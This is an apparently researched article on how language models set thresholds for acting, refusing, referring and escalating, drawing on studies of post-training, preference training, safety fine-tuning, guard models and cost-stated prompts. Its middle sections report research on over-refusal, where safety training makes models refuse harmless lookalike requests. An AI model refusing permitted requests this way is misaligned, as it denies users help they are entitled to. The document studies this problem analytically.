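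The overreaction is partly due to scale, because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds to everything. The base rate still gained weight in five of the six families when measured against the spread of each model's own log-odds. But the rise for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the wording named the human share first. Laubrock retested three families with this wording, and the base rate gained weight relative to the spread only in Gemma.

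Some developers have released a copy of their model after each stage of post-training. Two of these models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, lost discrimination on the textbook summaries during supervised fine-tuning. Apertus's d' fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and stayed near zero through the later preference and reinforcement stages. Most of the other results also appeared during supervised fine-tuning, but OLMo 3 Instruct didn't lose discrimination on the chats until preference training.

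Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions halfway through the network to locate the change. Copying the activations for the text made almost no difference. Copying the activations for the question and answer cue that followed the text moved each version of Apertus roughly to the other's performance or past it. At that depth, fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model used its representation of the text to answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the text also carried part of the change in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

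#### When fine-tuning helps

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes identified the true ones almost perfectly in every base model, but the Apertus base model tended to rate the false ones as truer (d' of −0.88), and the OLMo 2 base model did little better than chance (0.80). Both answered "False" nearly every time. Supervised fine-tuning raised d' to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could register. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged these statements perfectly. Post-training left Qwen3 unchanged and made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

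The training data may explain this. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contain 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but Laubrock found none that asked whether an AI had written a text. The data for Apertus were similar. Because this is only a correlation, Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgements of news articles. The table gives the d' of the resulting models' answers about authorship.

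| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct authorship labels | Random authorship labels | Judgements about topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries, which other AI models had written. It also pushed the answers on chats below chance, because some features that mark AI-written news are more typical of humans in chat. A probe that Laubrock trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats the wrong way round, and the fine-tuned model's answers followed the probe's ranking closely (a rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.04 after random labels). A small set of correct examples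 can therefore teach a model a rule that makes its answers worse on another kind of text.

Models trained on the random labels learned to answer the question but not when to say "AI", so their thresholds varied widely. Across three runs, the criterion ranged from −1.10, a strong tendency to say "AI", to +2.33, a very strong tendency to say "human".

The experiment shows that added examples can set the direction of a model's judgements. It does not explain what damaged the released OLMo 2's judgements, because the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the damage.

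### Learning from preferences

After imitation, many models learn from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. The usual way to turn these choices into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An option three times as strong as its rival should win 75% of their comparisons. Training adjusts the strengths until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

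A prediction can win comparisons often without being likely to come true. Suppose a robot pushes a cube on a table with a vase in the middle. The cube stops on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A truthful judge sees where the cube stopped and picks whichever of two predictions was closer. Left beats right half the time. The middle also beats left half the time, because it is closer whenever the cube stops on the right, and it beats right just as often. All three predictions therefore get the same strength. If the model treats strengths as probabilities, it gives the cube a one in three chance of hitting the vase, which never happens.

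*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a simulation. A robot arm had to push a cube past a protected object, and Qwen2.5-1.5B estimated the probabilities of 12 outcomes from a text description. The true probabilities came from simulating 80 variations of each push. On unseen layouts, the model's estimates of the chance of a hazard (hitting the object or dropping the cube) were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Bradley-Terry training with a truthful judge then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 variations produced.

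More comparisons did not help, because the training objective itself produces the distortion. Shi and colleagues had calculated the objective's optimum beforehand and predicted from it an average of 37.9 misplaced points. Training on the same comparisons with an objective that accounted for the judge's rule left at most about one point misplaced.

The effect on decisions depended on whether the threshold stayed the same. Before the feedback, the researchers set the robot to hold back when the estimated chance of a hazard was above 23%, weighting a hazard three times as heavily as a success. They then compared keeping that threshold with choosing a new one for each model. Utility in the table is the average score per decision, with 100 for a successful push and −300 for a hazard.

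| Model | Wrongly held back, threshold kept at 23% | Utility, threshold kept | New threshold for holding back | Utility, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 1.7% | 13.2 | 23% | 13.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, first run | 12.8% | 10.3 | 46% | 13.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, second run | 13.2% | 10.3 | 42% | 13.1 |
| Objective using the judge's rule, first run | 1.7% | 13.4 | 18% | 12.7 |
| Objective using the judge's rule, second run | 1.5% | 13.4 | 22% | 13.3 |

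The inflated estimates made the robot too cautious under the old threshold. Changing the threshold eliminated the loss, so the training had damaged the model's calibration but largely preserved its ranking of situations by risk. Ranking did get somewhat worse among pushes in the same layout. When the model had to choose the best of several, which requires no threshold, Bradley-Terry training lost 4.7 to 5.9 more points than the objective that used the judge's rule.

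Finding the new threshold required true outcomes, which comparisons are supposed to replace. The damage also depended on which outcomes gained probability. Nearly half of the misplaced probability went to physically impossible outcomes, all of which counted as hazards. When Shi and colleagues removed those outcomes and retrained, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced, but the average utility loss fell below one point. If a hazard was nine times as bad as a success was good, the overcautious model could do better than the model trained with the judge's rule, though the original model did better than both.

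Shi and colleagues tested one small model on one simulated task with one judge. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train assistants on comparisons, normally uses a reference model to limit how far the new model drifts, but they did not test that version. We can therefore only infer that preference training distorts the probabilities of chat assistants in the same way.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters' preferences could also set a threshold. Suppose raters compare "go to the emergency department" with "see a doctor tomorrow" for a patient with a 15% risk, and 70% prefer the first. The formula gives the emergency referral the higher strength, and a model that simply maximises strength will always recommend it. If the raters agree on the risks and differ only in their thresholds for referral, the model will end up with the median rater's threshold. In practice, raters also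 react to tone and length, so the threshold could reflect preferences unrelated to the harm of a missed emergency or an unnecessary referral.

### Safety examples and the mix of cases

Developers train a model on examples of refusals so that it learns to turn down harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that such training made two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but also made models refuse over 20% of harmless requests that merely look harmful. In a smaller model, refusals of harmless requests appeared early in fine-tuning. This may be because learning to refuse one request also makes a model more likely to refuse others that it represents similarly.

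The wording of the refusals has a large effect. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They varied whether the safety examples contained a stock refusal ("I can't help with that"), the reasons for refusing, or both. In one version, the reasons named the specific request. In the table, refusing is the action, results are averaged over two sets of harmful requests, and d' and c are calculated from the rates.

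| Model | Safety examples contain | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stock refusal and reasons | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| | Reasons only | 96% | 35% | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| | Reasons that name the request | 95.5% | 25% | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Stock refusal and reasons | 99.5% | 48% | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| | Reasons only | 95% | 24% | 2.4 | −0.5 |
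| | Reasons that name the request | 93% | 16% | 2.5 | −0.2 |

Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make it harder for a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The Llama results fit this, but Mistral's discrimination was no worse with the stock refusal. Hit rates were so close to 100% that d', the measure of discrimination, is imprecise, and small differences in it mean little. In both models, however, the threshold for refusing was much lower when the examples contained the stock sentence. Moving that sentence from the beginning of the response to the end cut Llama's refusals of harmless lookalikes from 60% to 44%.

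Adding harmless examples can bring the threshold for refusing back up, but they need to be well chosen. A harmless question about cooking does little to teach a model that "shoot" can refer to photography. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took phrases from harmful training requests that seemed to set off refusals and wrote 248 harmless requests around them. Training on these gave a better balance between staying safe and avoiding needless refusals than training on about 22,000 general-purpose examples.

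The proportion of safety examples in the training data also matters. *DataRx* (2026) varied it while fine-tuning models on mathematics problems, and found that improvements in safety generally came with more needless refusals. However, a larger share did not reliably make the models safer. With one set of safety examples, adding more made them less safe, which the paper attributes to noisy data.

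The proportions of safe and unsafe examples in the training data should affect a classifier's threshold, because the classifier learns how common each answer is and uses that as the base rate. If half the examples are unsafe and a post contains no evidence either way, the classifier should give it a 50% chance of being unsafe. With twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, it should give the same post a 33% chance. If it still flags anything above 50%, it needs evidence twice as strong to flag a post.

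For general-purpose assistants, the link between released models' thresholds and their training data is mostly inferred. The opposite criteria of the two Mistral Small releases show that the threshold for recommending a tool moved, but not which examples or rewards moved it. The closest to direct evidence comes from a guard model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes preliminary experiments that doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from an even split. The model became more permissive and reclassified some borderline items from unsafe to safe, as the reasoning about base rates predicts. The report gives no figures for this, and a later passage contradicts it by describing the model with extra safe examples as the stricter one.

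The Qwen team then used this effect to identify borderline items. They trained a strict and a permissive model on different mixes of data and labelled the items on which the two disagreed as "controversial". The released guard can also apply this label, and users decide whether to treat such items as safe or unsafe. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, treating them as unsafe gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an F1 score (which combines precision and hit rate) of 91.4, against 76.0 for treating them as safe. On ToxicChat, treating them as unsafe gives 68.9, against 82.8 for treating them as safe. The two benchmarks have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, so a guard tuned to one will look too strict or too lax on the other.

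Another guard, *DT-Guard* (2026), was trained on a mix of 55% safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline examples. Its developers chose this mix partly to limit over-refusal, but they did not report testing that choice. If the guard learned these proportions as its base rate, it will overestimate the risk of posts on a platform where unsafe posts are much rarer.

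## Stating the costs in the prompt, or setting the threshold outside the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change when it acts, either by telling it how bad each error is or by asking it only for a probability and applying the threshold in ordinary code. General instructions shift thresholds, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found with system prompts that prioritised refusing. A prompt that states how much worse one error is than the other is harder to follow, because the model has to reach one particular threshold.

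### Telling the model the costs

In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues added a plain-language sentence to the prompt stating how serious a missed emergency was relative to a needless referral. They used seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, so the correct threshold for referral ranged from 99% down to 1%. They worked out the ratio implied by each model's decisions on all 1,248 cases and compared it with the ratio in the prompt.

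With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The implied ratios of GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with none stayed high and barely changed with the prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. If a model told to use a ratio of 100 acts on a ratio of 20, its threshold for referral is 4.8% instead of 1%, so it would not refer a patient with a 3% risk.

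Results were similar when the prompt gave the probability threshold instead of the cost ratio, so difficulty converting the ratio into a threshold probably doesn't explain why the weaker models did worse.

For GPT-5-mini with reasoning, stating a ratio of 5 or 10 raised the share of clear emergencies caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. A lower threshold normally causes more false alarms, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions follow its probabilities more consistently.

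A model that follows the stated cost ratio can still make bad decisions, because it compares the threshold with its own probabilities, which are often poorly calibrated. If a model underestimates risk by half and applies a 9.1% threshold, it will send home patients whose true risk is up to 18%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested stating a cost ratio in the prompt when a model had to choose between acting alone and escalating to a person. The prompt said that a wrong answer "costs 4× more than escalating", which they took to imply a 75% threshold for acting alone. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when its stated accuracy was below 75% and acted alone when it was above.

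| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B, correct decisions | GPT-5-mini, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the stated costs and reasoning. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with the stated costs alone, perhaps because its lowest reasoning setting still allows a little reasoning. Figures from the runs with more reasoning are less precise because those runs used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

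The scores also count small and large mistakes equally. Acting at 74% accuracy has an expected cost of 1.04, barely more than the cost of 1 for asking, while acting at 55% has an expected cost of 1.8. The 13% of decisions that GPT-5-mini still got wrong could therefore have added very little expected cost or quite a lot. The task was also easier than most real ones because the prompt supplied both the costs and the model's accuracy, leaving only a short calculation.

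### Instructions that backfire

In weaker models, small changes in wording can undo the effect of stating a cost ratio. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on classifying 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, without reasoning first. The prompts used 11 different cost ratios and three ways of wording them. If a model uses the ratio properly, raising the relative cost of a miss from 2 to 20 should make it more likely to answer "high", and raising the relative cost of a false alarm by the same amount should make it less likely to.

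Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B passed with the original wording, which described "the cost of a false negative" as a multiple of the cost of a false positive. Both failed with two paraphrases of it, and the smaller models failed with all three wordings. When the prompt called a missed diagnosis "X-fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert, Qwen 2.5 32B became less likely to answer "high" as X increased. In most of the tests, the models responded to a larger number in much the same way whichever error it described.

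Probes could recover from the models' activations which error was worse according to the prompt, but the models rarely used this information correctly. The question asked for a patient's level of risk, not an action, and that risk doesn't depend on the costs of errors. A model could therefore reasonably have left its answer unchanged, but this doesn't justify answers that moved in the wrong direction.

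Stronger models decide much more consistently when the same tradeoff is reworded. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models the same decisions in three equivalent forms. For example, they described one tradeoff as a 33% threshold for acting, a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at odds of 2 to 1. For the most capable models, a rule fitted to two of the forms predicted decisions in the third with an AUROC close to 1. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

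Even fairly strong models sometimes move in the wrong direction when the prompt states the costs. In their revealed-preference study, Yamin and colleagues stated costs for a false alarm, a miss and a deferral, then measured, in doublings, how far each model's implied cost ratios moved from their defaults towards the stated ones. If the default ratio is 2 and the stated ratio is 8, an implied ratio of 4 is halfway there, 16 is an overshoot, and 1 is a move in the wrong direction.

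GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often, but it still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and was the most likely to stop short. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way. Some of these moves in the wrong direction may be measurement error, since the ratios are hard to estimate for a model that nearly always defers.

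Yamin and colleagues also calculated how much each instruction would reduce total cost if the model fully adopted the stated costs. The actual reductions were only moderately correlated with this prediction (0.56). The correlation rose to 0.91 when the prediction used the costs each model had actually adopted. This correlation is high partly because the adopted costs and the reductions are derived from the same decisions, but it still suggests that the models fell short mostly because they adopted the stated costs imperfectly, not because they chose erratically.

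### Supplying a probability

A developer can put a probability in the prompt instead of the costs. The next table shows how often decisions in the same study matched the implied costs, which the researchers estimated separately for each kind of prompt.

| Model | Neither supplied | Model's own probability supplied | Correct probability supplied | Costs stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
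| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |

Supplying a probability made every model more consistent, while stating the costs made a large difference only for Llama. But a model can consistently follow costs that nobody wants, and supplying the probability also made the models act as if deferring were more costly.

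This can change the advice even when the probability is right. For the patient with a 20% risk of an emergency, calling a nurse had a lower expected cost (0.5) than referral (0.8). If the figure "20%" makes the model act as if the call cost 1, it will recommend referral instead.

The effect was large enough that predictions of the savings failed when they ignored it. Those predictions assumed that a supplied probability changes only the model's estimate of the risk, and so helps most where that estimate had been worst. Their correlation with the actual savings was weak and negative (−0.26). Allowing for the change in implied costs raised the correlation to 0.75. A developer who supplies a better probability therefore has to measure the threshold again.

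### Letting code make the decision

With an external threshold, the model never weighs the costs at all. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues describe how a hospital could set one:

1. Ask the model for the probability of an emergency, without mentioning costs or actions.
2. Have clinicians review a sample of local cases and record which ones were emergencies.
3. Agree on a cost ratio, try each possible cut-off on the reviewed cases, and keep the one with the lowest total cost.
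4. For each new patient, ask for the probability in the same way and have a line of code compare it with the cut-off.

The first step leaves out the costs because mentioning them can distort the probability, as it did for the small models in the October benchmark by Yamin and colleagues.

Here is an invented sample of 200 reviewed patients, 20 of whom had an emergency. The model underestimates most of the risks badly.

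| Risk reported by the model | Patients | Emergencies | Cost of referring this group and all higher ones, at a ratio of 10 | The same, at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 3% | 50 | 4 | 71 | 81 |
| 8% | 20 | 7 | 65 | 115 |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 122 | 242 |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless referral, the best policy is to refer everyone with a reported risk of 8% or more. That produces 15 needless referrals and 5 misses, for a weighted total of 65 when each miss counts as 10. The textbook threshold of 9.1% would refer only the top group and bring the total to 122. It does worse because it relies on the reported risks being accurate, and the group with a reported risk of 8% has a true risk of 35%. If the hospital later decides that a miss is 20 times as bad, it can recalculate the totals from the same 200 cases and lower the threshold to 3%.

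The cut-off compensates for the faulty scale of the model's estimates without changing the estimates themselves. It can't help if the estimates rank patients in the wrong order. If one in ten patients in every group had one of the 20 emergencies, even the best cut-off would mean referring every patient, at a cost of 180.

Choosing a cut-off and judging it on the same cases makes it look better than it is. Yamin and colleagues did this when they plotted the best cut-offs for their triage cases, so their plots show what a well-chosen cut-off could achieve on those cases, not how well it would work on new patients. When events are rare, a random sample may also contain no true cases. If one case in 1,000 is true, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, and a cut-off that flags nothing in such a sample will look perfect. Reviewers then have to include extra suspicious cases and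 weight the results to reflect how often such cases actually occur.

### How many reviewed cases are enough

Typed decision models are built for setting the threshold outside the model. They take an input and a list of permitted answers, and return a probability for each answer instead of text. Typesafe AI released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and describes its probabilities as well calibrated.

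Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested whether a developer can rely on such scores. They compared Jev and several other typed models with more conventional classifiers on six datasets, covering moderation, attacks on AI systems and document search. They set a limit on the share of harmful items among those a system allows, or of relevant documents among those it discards, and compared three ways to choose the cut-off:

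- Trust the score. To keep the harmful share below 15%, allow everything that scores below 15%.
- Pick the most permissive cut-off that stayed within the limit on reviewed cases.
- Accept a cut-off only if a statistical test on the reviewed cases shows that it is probably within the limit. This method is called Learn Then Test.

| Method | Cut-offs checked on new cases | Over the limit | Average excess, in percentage points | Settings without a usable cut-off |
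|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the score | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 32 |
| Best on reviewed cases | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 73 |
| Statistical test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 129 |

As expected, the cut-offs chosen on reviewed cases broke the limit about half the time, because a cut-off that only just meets the limit on one sample will often slightly exceed it on the next. These breaches were small, whereas trusting the score sometimes led to large ones, with an excess of as much as 73 points.

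The statistical test calculates how often a cut-off whose true rate of harmful cases is exactly at the limit would do this well by luck. Suppose the limit is 5%, and 2 of 100 allowed cases turn out to be harmful. A cut-off with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer harmful cases 11.8% of the time, so a test that allows a 10% chance of error rejects the cut-off, even though its observed rate is only 2%. With one harmful case in 100, the cut-off would pass. If no cases are harmful, 45 allowed cases are enough to pass at a limit of 5%, but a limit of 1% requires 230.

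The test is so cautious that, at the 5% limit, a cut-off passed in only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. In the other 37, the system has to either block everything or keep every document.

Limiting the harmful share is also a different goal from minimising cost at a given ratio. The limit applies to the average risk of everything allowed, whereas a cost ratio sets the highest risk at which an item is still worth allowing. On the moderation dataset WildGuardMix, allowing only prompts that Jev scored below 15% let through 68.7% of harmless prompts, and 3.3% of the allowed prompts were harmful. The statistical test found a cut-off that let through 96.8% of harmless prompts, and 12.8% of the allowed prompts were harmful. Both met the 15% limit, and which is better depends on how bad it is to allow a harmful prompt.

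### Poor calibration and poor ranking

For Qwen3Guard, a small guard model and one of the conventional classifiers, a fitted cut-off worked well despite bad calibration. On a set of prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in text that an AI system reads, the model's scores were off by an average of 47 percentage points but had an AUROC of 0.968. Taking the scores at face value with a limit of 15% let through every harmless input, but 47.8% of the allowed inputs were attacks. The cut-off from the statistical test let through 93.1% of the harmless inputs and reduced the share of attacks among allowed inputs to 13.5%.

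Span-01, a typed decision model, had a similar calibration error on the same data (44 points) but an AUROC of 0.288, which is worse than guessing. Neither of the methods that used reviewed cases found a cut-off for Span-01.

A model can also be well calibrated and still rank cases poorly. If it gives every case a 50% risk on a balanced test, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the cases at all. On a test of document search, the open model Kev had a calibration error of only 5 points but an AUROC of 0.599. After training on labelled examples, its calibration error rose to 16 points and its AUROC to 0.81. At the 15% limit, the trained version had a cut-off that passed the statistical test and removed half of the irrelevant documents, while the original had no cut-off that passed. A developer comparing models for use with an external cut-off should therefore look at the ranking first.

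### When the base rate changes

A cut-off fitted to old cases can become wrong even if the model stays the same. Suppose an outbreak makes emergencies three times as common in the invented sample, while each emergency looks the same as before. The model's estimate for the second group is still 3%, but 12 of the group's 58 patients now have emergencies, a true risk of 21%. At a ratio of 10, lowering the cut-off from 8% to 3% reduces the total cost from 165 to 91. If emergencies instead became a tenth as common, the true risk in the 8% group would drop from 35% to about 5%, and those patients should stay at home.

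In the datasets Messoudi and Mansar used, 44–67% of the items were harmful or relevant. Their statistical guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same mix, so none of those cut-offs would suit a platform where one post in 1,000 is harmful.

Moderate changes in how common each answer is do less damage. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, resampled five test sets to create such changes. They set a confidence cut-off that accepted 80% of a model's answers and passed the rest to a person, then kept it fixed. Under moderate shifts, the error rate among Jev's accepted answers rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial sentiment and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question type.

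This is consistent with the invented example, because the cut-off governed confidence in any answer, so changes in different categories could partly cancel out, and the shifts were far smaller than going from half the cases to one in 1,000. Stronger shifts increased Jev's calibration error more. On hate speech, the error rose by 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 for DeBERTa, a conventional classifier the researchers had trained on the task.

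Jev's mistakes before any shift were a bigger problem. On hate speech, 42.4% of its accepted answers were wrong, compared with 22.4% for DeBERTa.

A developer can partly correct for a new base rate without labelling new cases. Iqbal and colleagues tested a method that uses the model's average probability for each answer on old cases to approximate the old base rate. It then adjusts the probabilities on new cases for an estimated change in the base rate, averages them to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. On hate speech, this lowered Jev's average calibration error only from 27.1 to 25.4 points. A correction that also used labelled cases from before the shift lowered it to 7.1, because most of the error existed before the shift.

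Jev's interface rounds probabilities to two decimal places, so it can't support a threshold of 0.1%, which a cost ratio of 999 would require. Repeated calls with the same input also returned probabilities that differed by as much as 0.29, although the most likely answer rarely changed. A case near a fixed cut-off could therefore get different decisions on different calls.

### Passing a query to a stronger model

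Many companies use a confidence cut-off to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a more expensive model if the cheap one's confidence is below the cut-off. The expensive model replaces the person in the agent's rule, but it can be wrong on the same questions as the cheap one.

As with Shaikh's handovers, the choice should depend on how much the second model is likely to improve the answer. If using it costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer, it has to raise the chance of a right one by more than 10 percentage points. Going from 75% to 95% is worth it, but going from 50% to 55% isn't, even though the cheap model is very unsure.

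Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much a confidence score adds. It compares passing on the least confident questions with passing on the same number at random, and averages the gain in accuracy over every possible number of questions. For two models,

average gain = a(1 − a)(A₁ − ½) − b(1 − b)(A₂ − ½)

where a and b are the shares of questions that the cheap and expensive models answer correctly. A₁ is the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence for predicting its own correct answers, and A₂ is the AUROC of that same confidence for predicting the expensive model's correct answers.

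Suppose a cheap model is right 60% of the time, an expensive one is right 80% of the time, and A₁ is 0.8. If the cheap model's confidence carries no information about whether the expensive model is right, A₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2 percentage points. If low confidence mostly marks questions that are hard for both models, A₂ might be 0.75, which subtracts 0.16 × 0.25, or 4 points, and leaves a gain of 3.2. A confidence score can therefore separate the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones well and still be of little use for deciding which questions to send to the expensive model.

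Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, on five benchmarks with nine kinds of confidence score. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models failed to improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Each extra model needs another cut-off, and the longer cascades often performed better on the questions used to choose the cut-offs than on new ones.

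To test whether better confidence scores would change this, Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9, well above the 0.63 to 0.80 of the real scores. With these simulated scores, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks, but the gains disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard each question was for the other models.

These results count every error equally. In triage, a developer would compare the likely harm from each model's errors, and a stronger model that rarely misses emergencies could be worth calling even if its overall accuracy were no higher.

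### Choosing between a prompt and a cut-off

| | Costs stated in the prompt | Cut-off applied in code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed cases | None to begin with, but some to check the result | Dozens to hundreds, more if true cases are rare |
| New cost ratio | Change a sentence and test again | Recount errors on the same cases |
| New kind of decision | Possible at once, with an unknown threshold | Needs its own reviewed cases |
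| Typical failure | The model responds too little, too much or the wrong way | The cut-off becomes outdated without anyone noticing |

A cut-off applied in code suits a decision that recurs many times in the same form, such as whether to send a patient to the emergency department or escalate a security alert. The code applies it the same way every time, and an auditor can read it. An agent doing office work faces too many kinds of decision for anyone to collect reviewed cases for each, so stating the costs in the prompt is often the only practical choice. That is a reasonable choice for a strong model that reasons before acting, but a poor one for a small model that doesn't.

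A team with enough labelled examples to set a cut-off may not need a language model. Iqbal and colleagues found that DeBERTa overtook Jev with between 100 and 250 labelled examples on hate speech, and between 250 and 500 on financial sentiment. It needed between 2,500 and 5,000 to overtake Jev at sorting requests into 64 kinds. With 150 kinds, DeBERTa had no clear lead even after training on all 14,939 examples.

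A cut-off in code also leaves the model to explain a decision it didn't make. If the cut-off triggers a referral and the model then writes the advice freely, the reply may soften the referral, as free-text replies often did in AcuityBench. The developer has to tell the model the decision and check that the reply conveys it.

Reviewed cases can also improve a stated ratio. Yamin and colleagues point out that a hospital can convert its best cut-off into a cost ratio and put that in the prompt. The hospital could also try several ratios on the reviewed cases and keep the one that leads to the lowest total cost. If the model responds too weakly to the stated ratio, the hospital may have to state a ratio of 100 to get the behaviour that suits a ratio of 20. The best ratio to state would depend on the model, its reasoning setting and the wording of the prompt, so the hospital would have to repeat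 the test whenever it changed any of them.

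## Whether fine-tuning corrects the threshold

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could correct a threshold without a special prompt or an external cut-off. It might move the threshold for acting, for example from 50% to 10%. It might improve discrimination, the model's ability to tell emergencies from ordinary cases. Or it might teach the model a procedure for choosing an action from a probability and the harms of the two possible errors, so that the same model could refer at 9.1% in one clinic and at 25% in another. Better decisions after training don't show which of these changes occurred. If the harms later change, a threshold that was only moved will be wrong, but a model that learned the procedure should adapt, though its decisions will still depend on how accurate its probabilities are.

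### Teaching the procedure

Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the six small models from their October 2026 benchmark on worked examples of decisions. Each target combined the model's own elicited probability with the action that had the lower expected cost at that probability. If a model put a student's risk of dropping out at 20% and the threshold for stepping in was 9.1%, the target was to report 20% and step in, whether or not the student dropped out. Because the researchers never trained on real outcomes, any improvement had to come from steadier probabilities or better use of the costs, not from better estimates of risk.

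One training style used short answers with only the probability and the action. The other added the model's own reasoning about the risk, followed by the expected-cost calculation. The researchers kept five of the 20 subject areas out of training, and each run also left out two of the eight framings. In half the runs, the two omitted framings made up a whole class, such as betting and trading. In the other half, the training data still included a closely related framing for each.

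Short-answer training made every model contradict its own stated probability less often, in every comparison. Almost all of the improvement carried over to new subjects. For five of the models, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The models did much worse with new framings. When training left out a whole class of framing, they still chose the wrong action in 16–43% of decisions.

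Training with reasoning worked better on familiar framings, where Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs less than 2% of the time. But on an unfamiliar class, three of the six models did worse after this training than they had before it with only a prompt to reason.

A bet shows why a new framing is hard for a fine-tuned model. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays back 11 if the student drops out. The buyer loses 1 if the student stays and gains 10 if the student drops out, so the threshold for buying is 1/11, or 9.1%, the same as for offering support. A model that has learned to look for "the cost of unneeded support" won't find it in the bet. The models seem to have learned the calculation partly as a set of templates. This considerably limits how much fine-tuning can help, because users will describe losses in ways that no training set anticipates.

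The stated probabilities showed the opposite pattern. Short-answer training cut their excess distortion from 16–24 percentage points to 2–12. New framings added at most two points to the remaining distortion, while new subjects doubled or tripled it.

The training also preserves whatever is wrong with a model's estimates, so a developer still has to check the probabilities against real outcomes.

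### Reading an accuracy and knowing it

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught Qwen3.5-9B a similar calculation for deciding whether to act alone or escalate to a person. Each training response converted the accuracy stated in the prompt to an error rate and multiplied that by how bad an error was relative to an escalation. If the result exceeded 1, the model escalated. With a stated accuracy of 91%, an error ten times as bad as an escalation gives 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, so the model should act alone. If the error is 20 times as bad, the result is 1.8 and the model should escalate.

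The training covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The fine-tuned model made the right decision in 98–100% of cases, including 100% on film ratings, which it had not seen in training. Before fine-tuning, the best combination of prompt and reasoning reached 78.8% at a cost ratio of 4.

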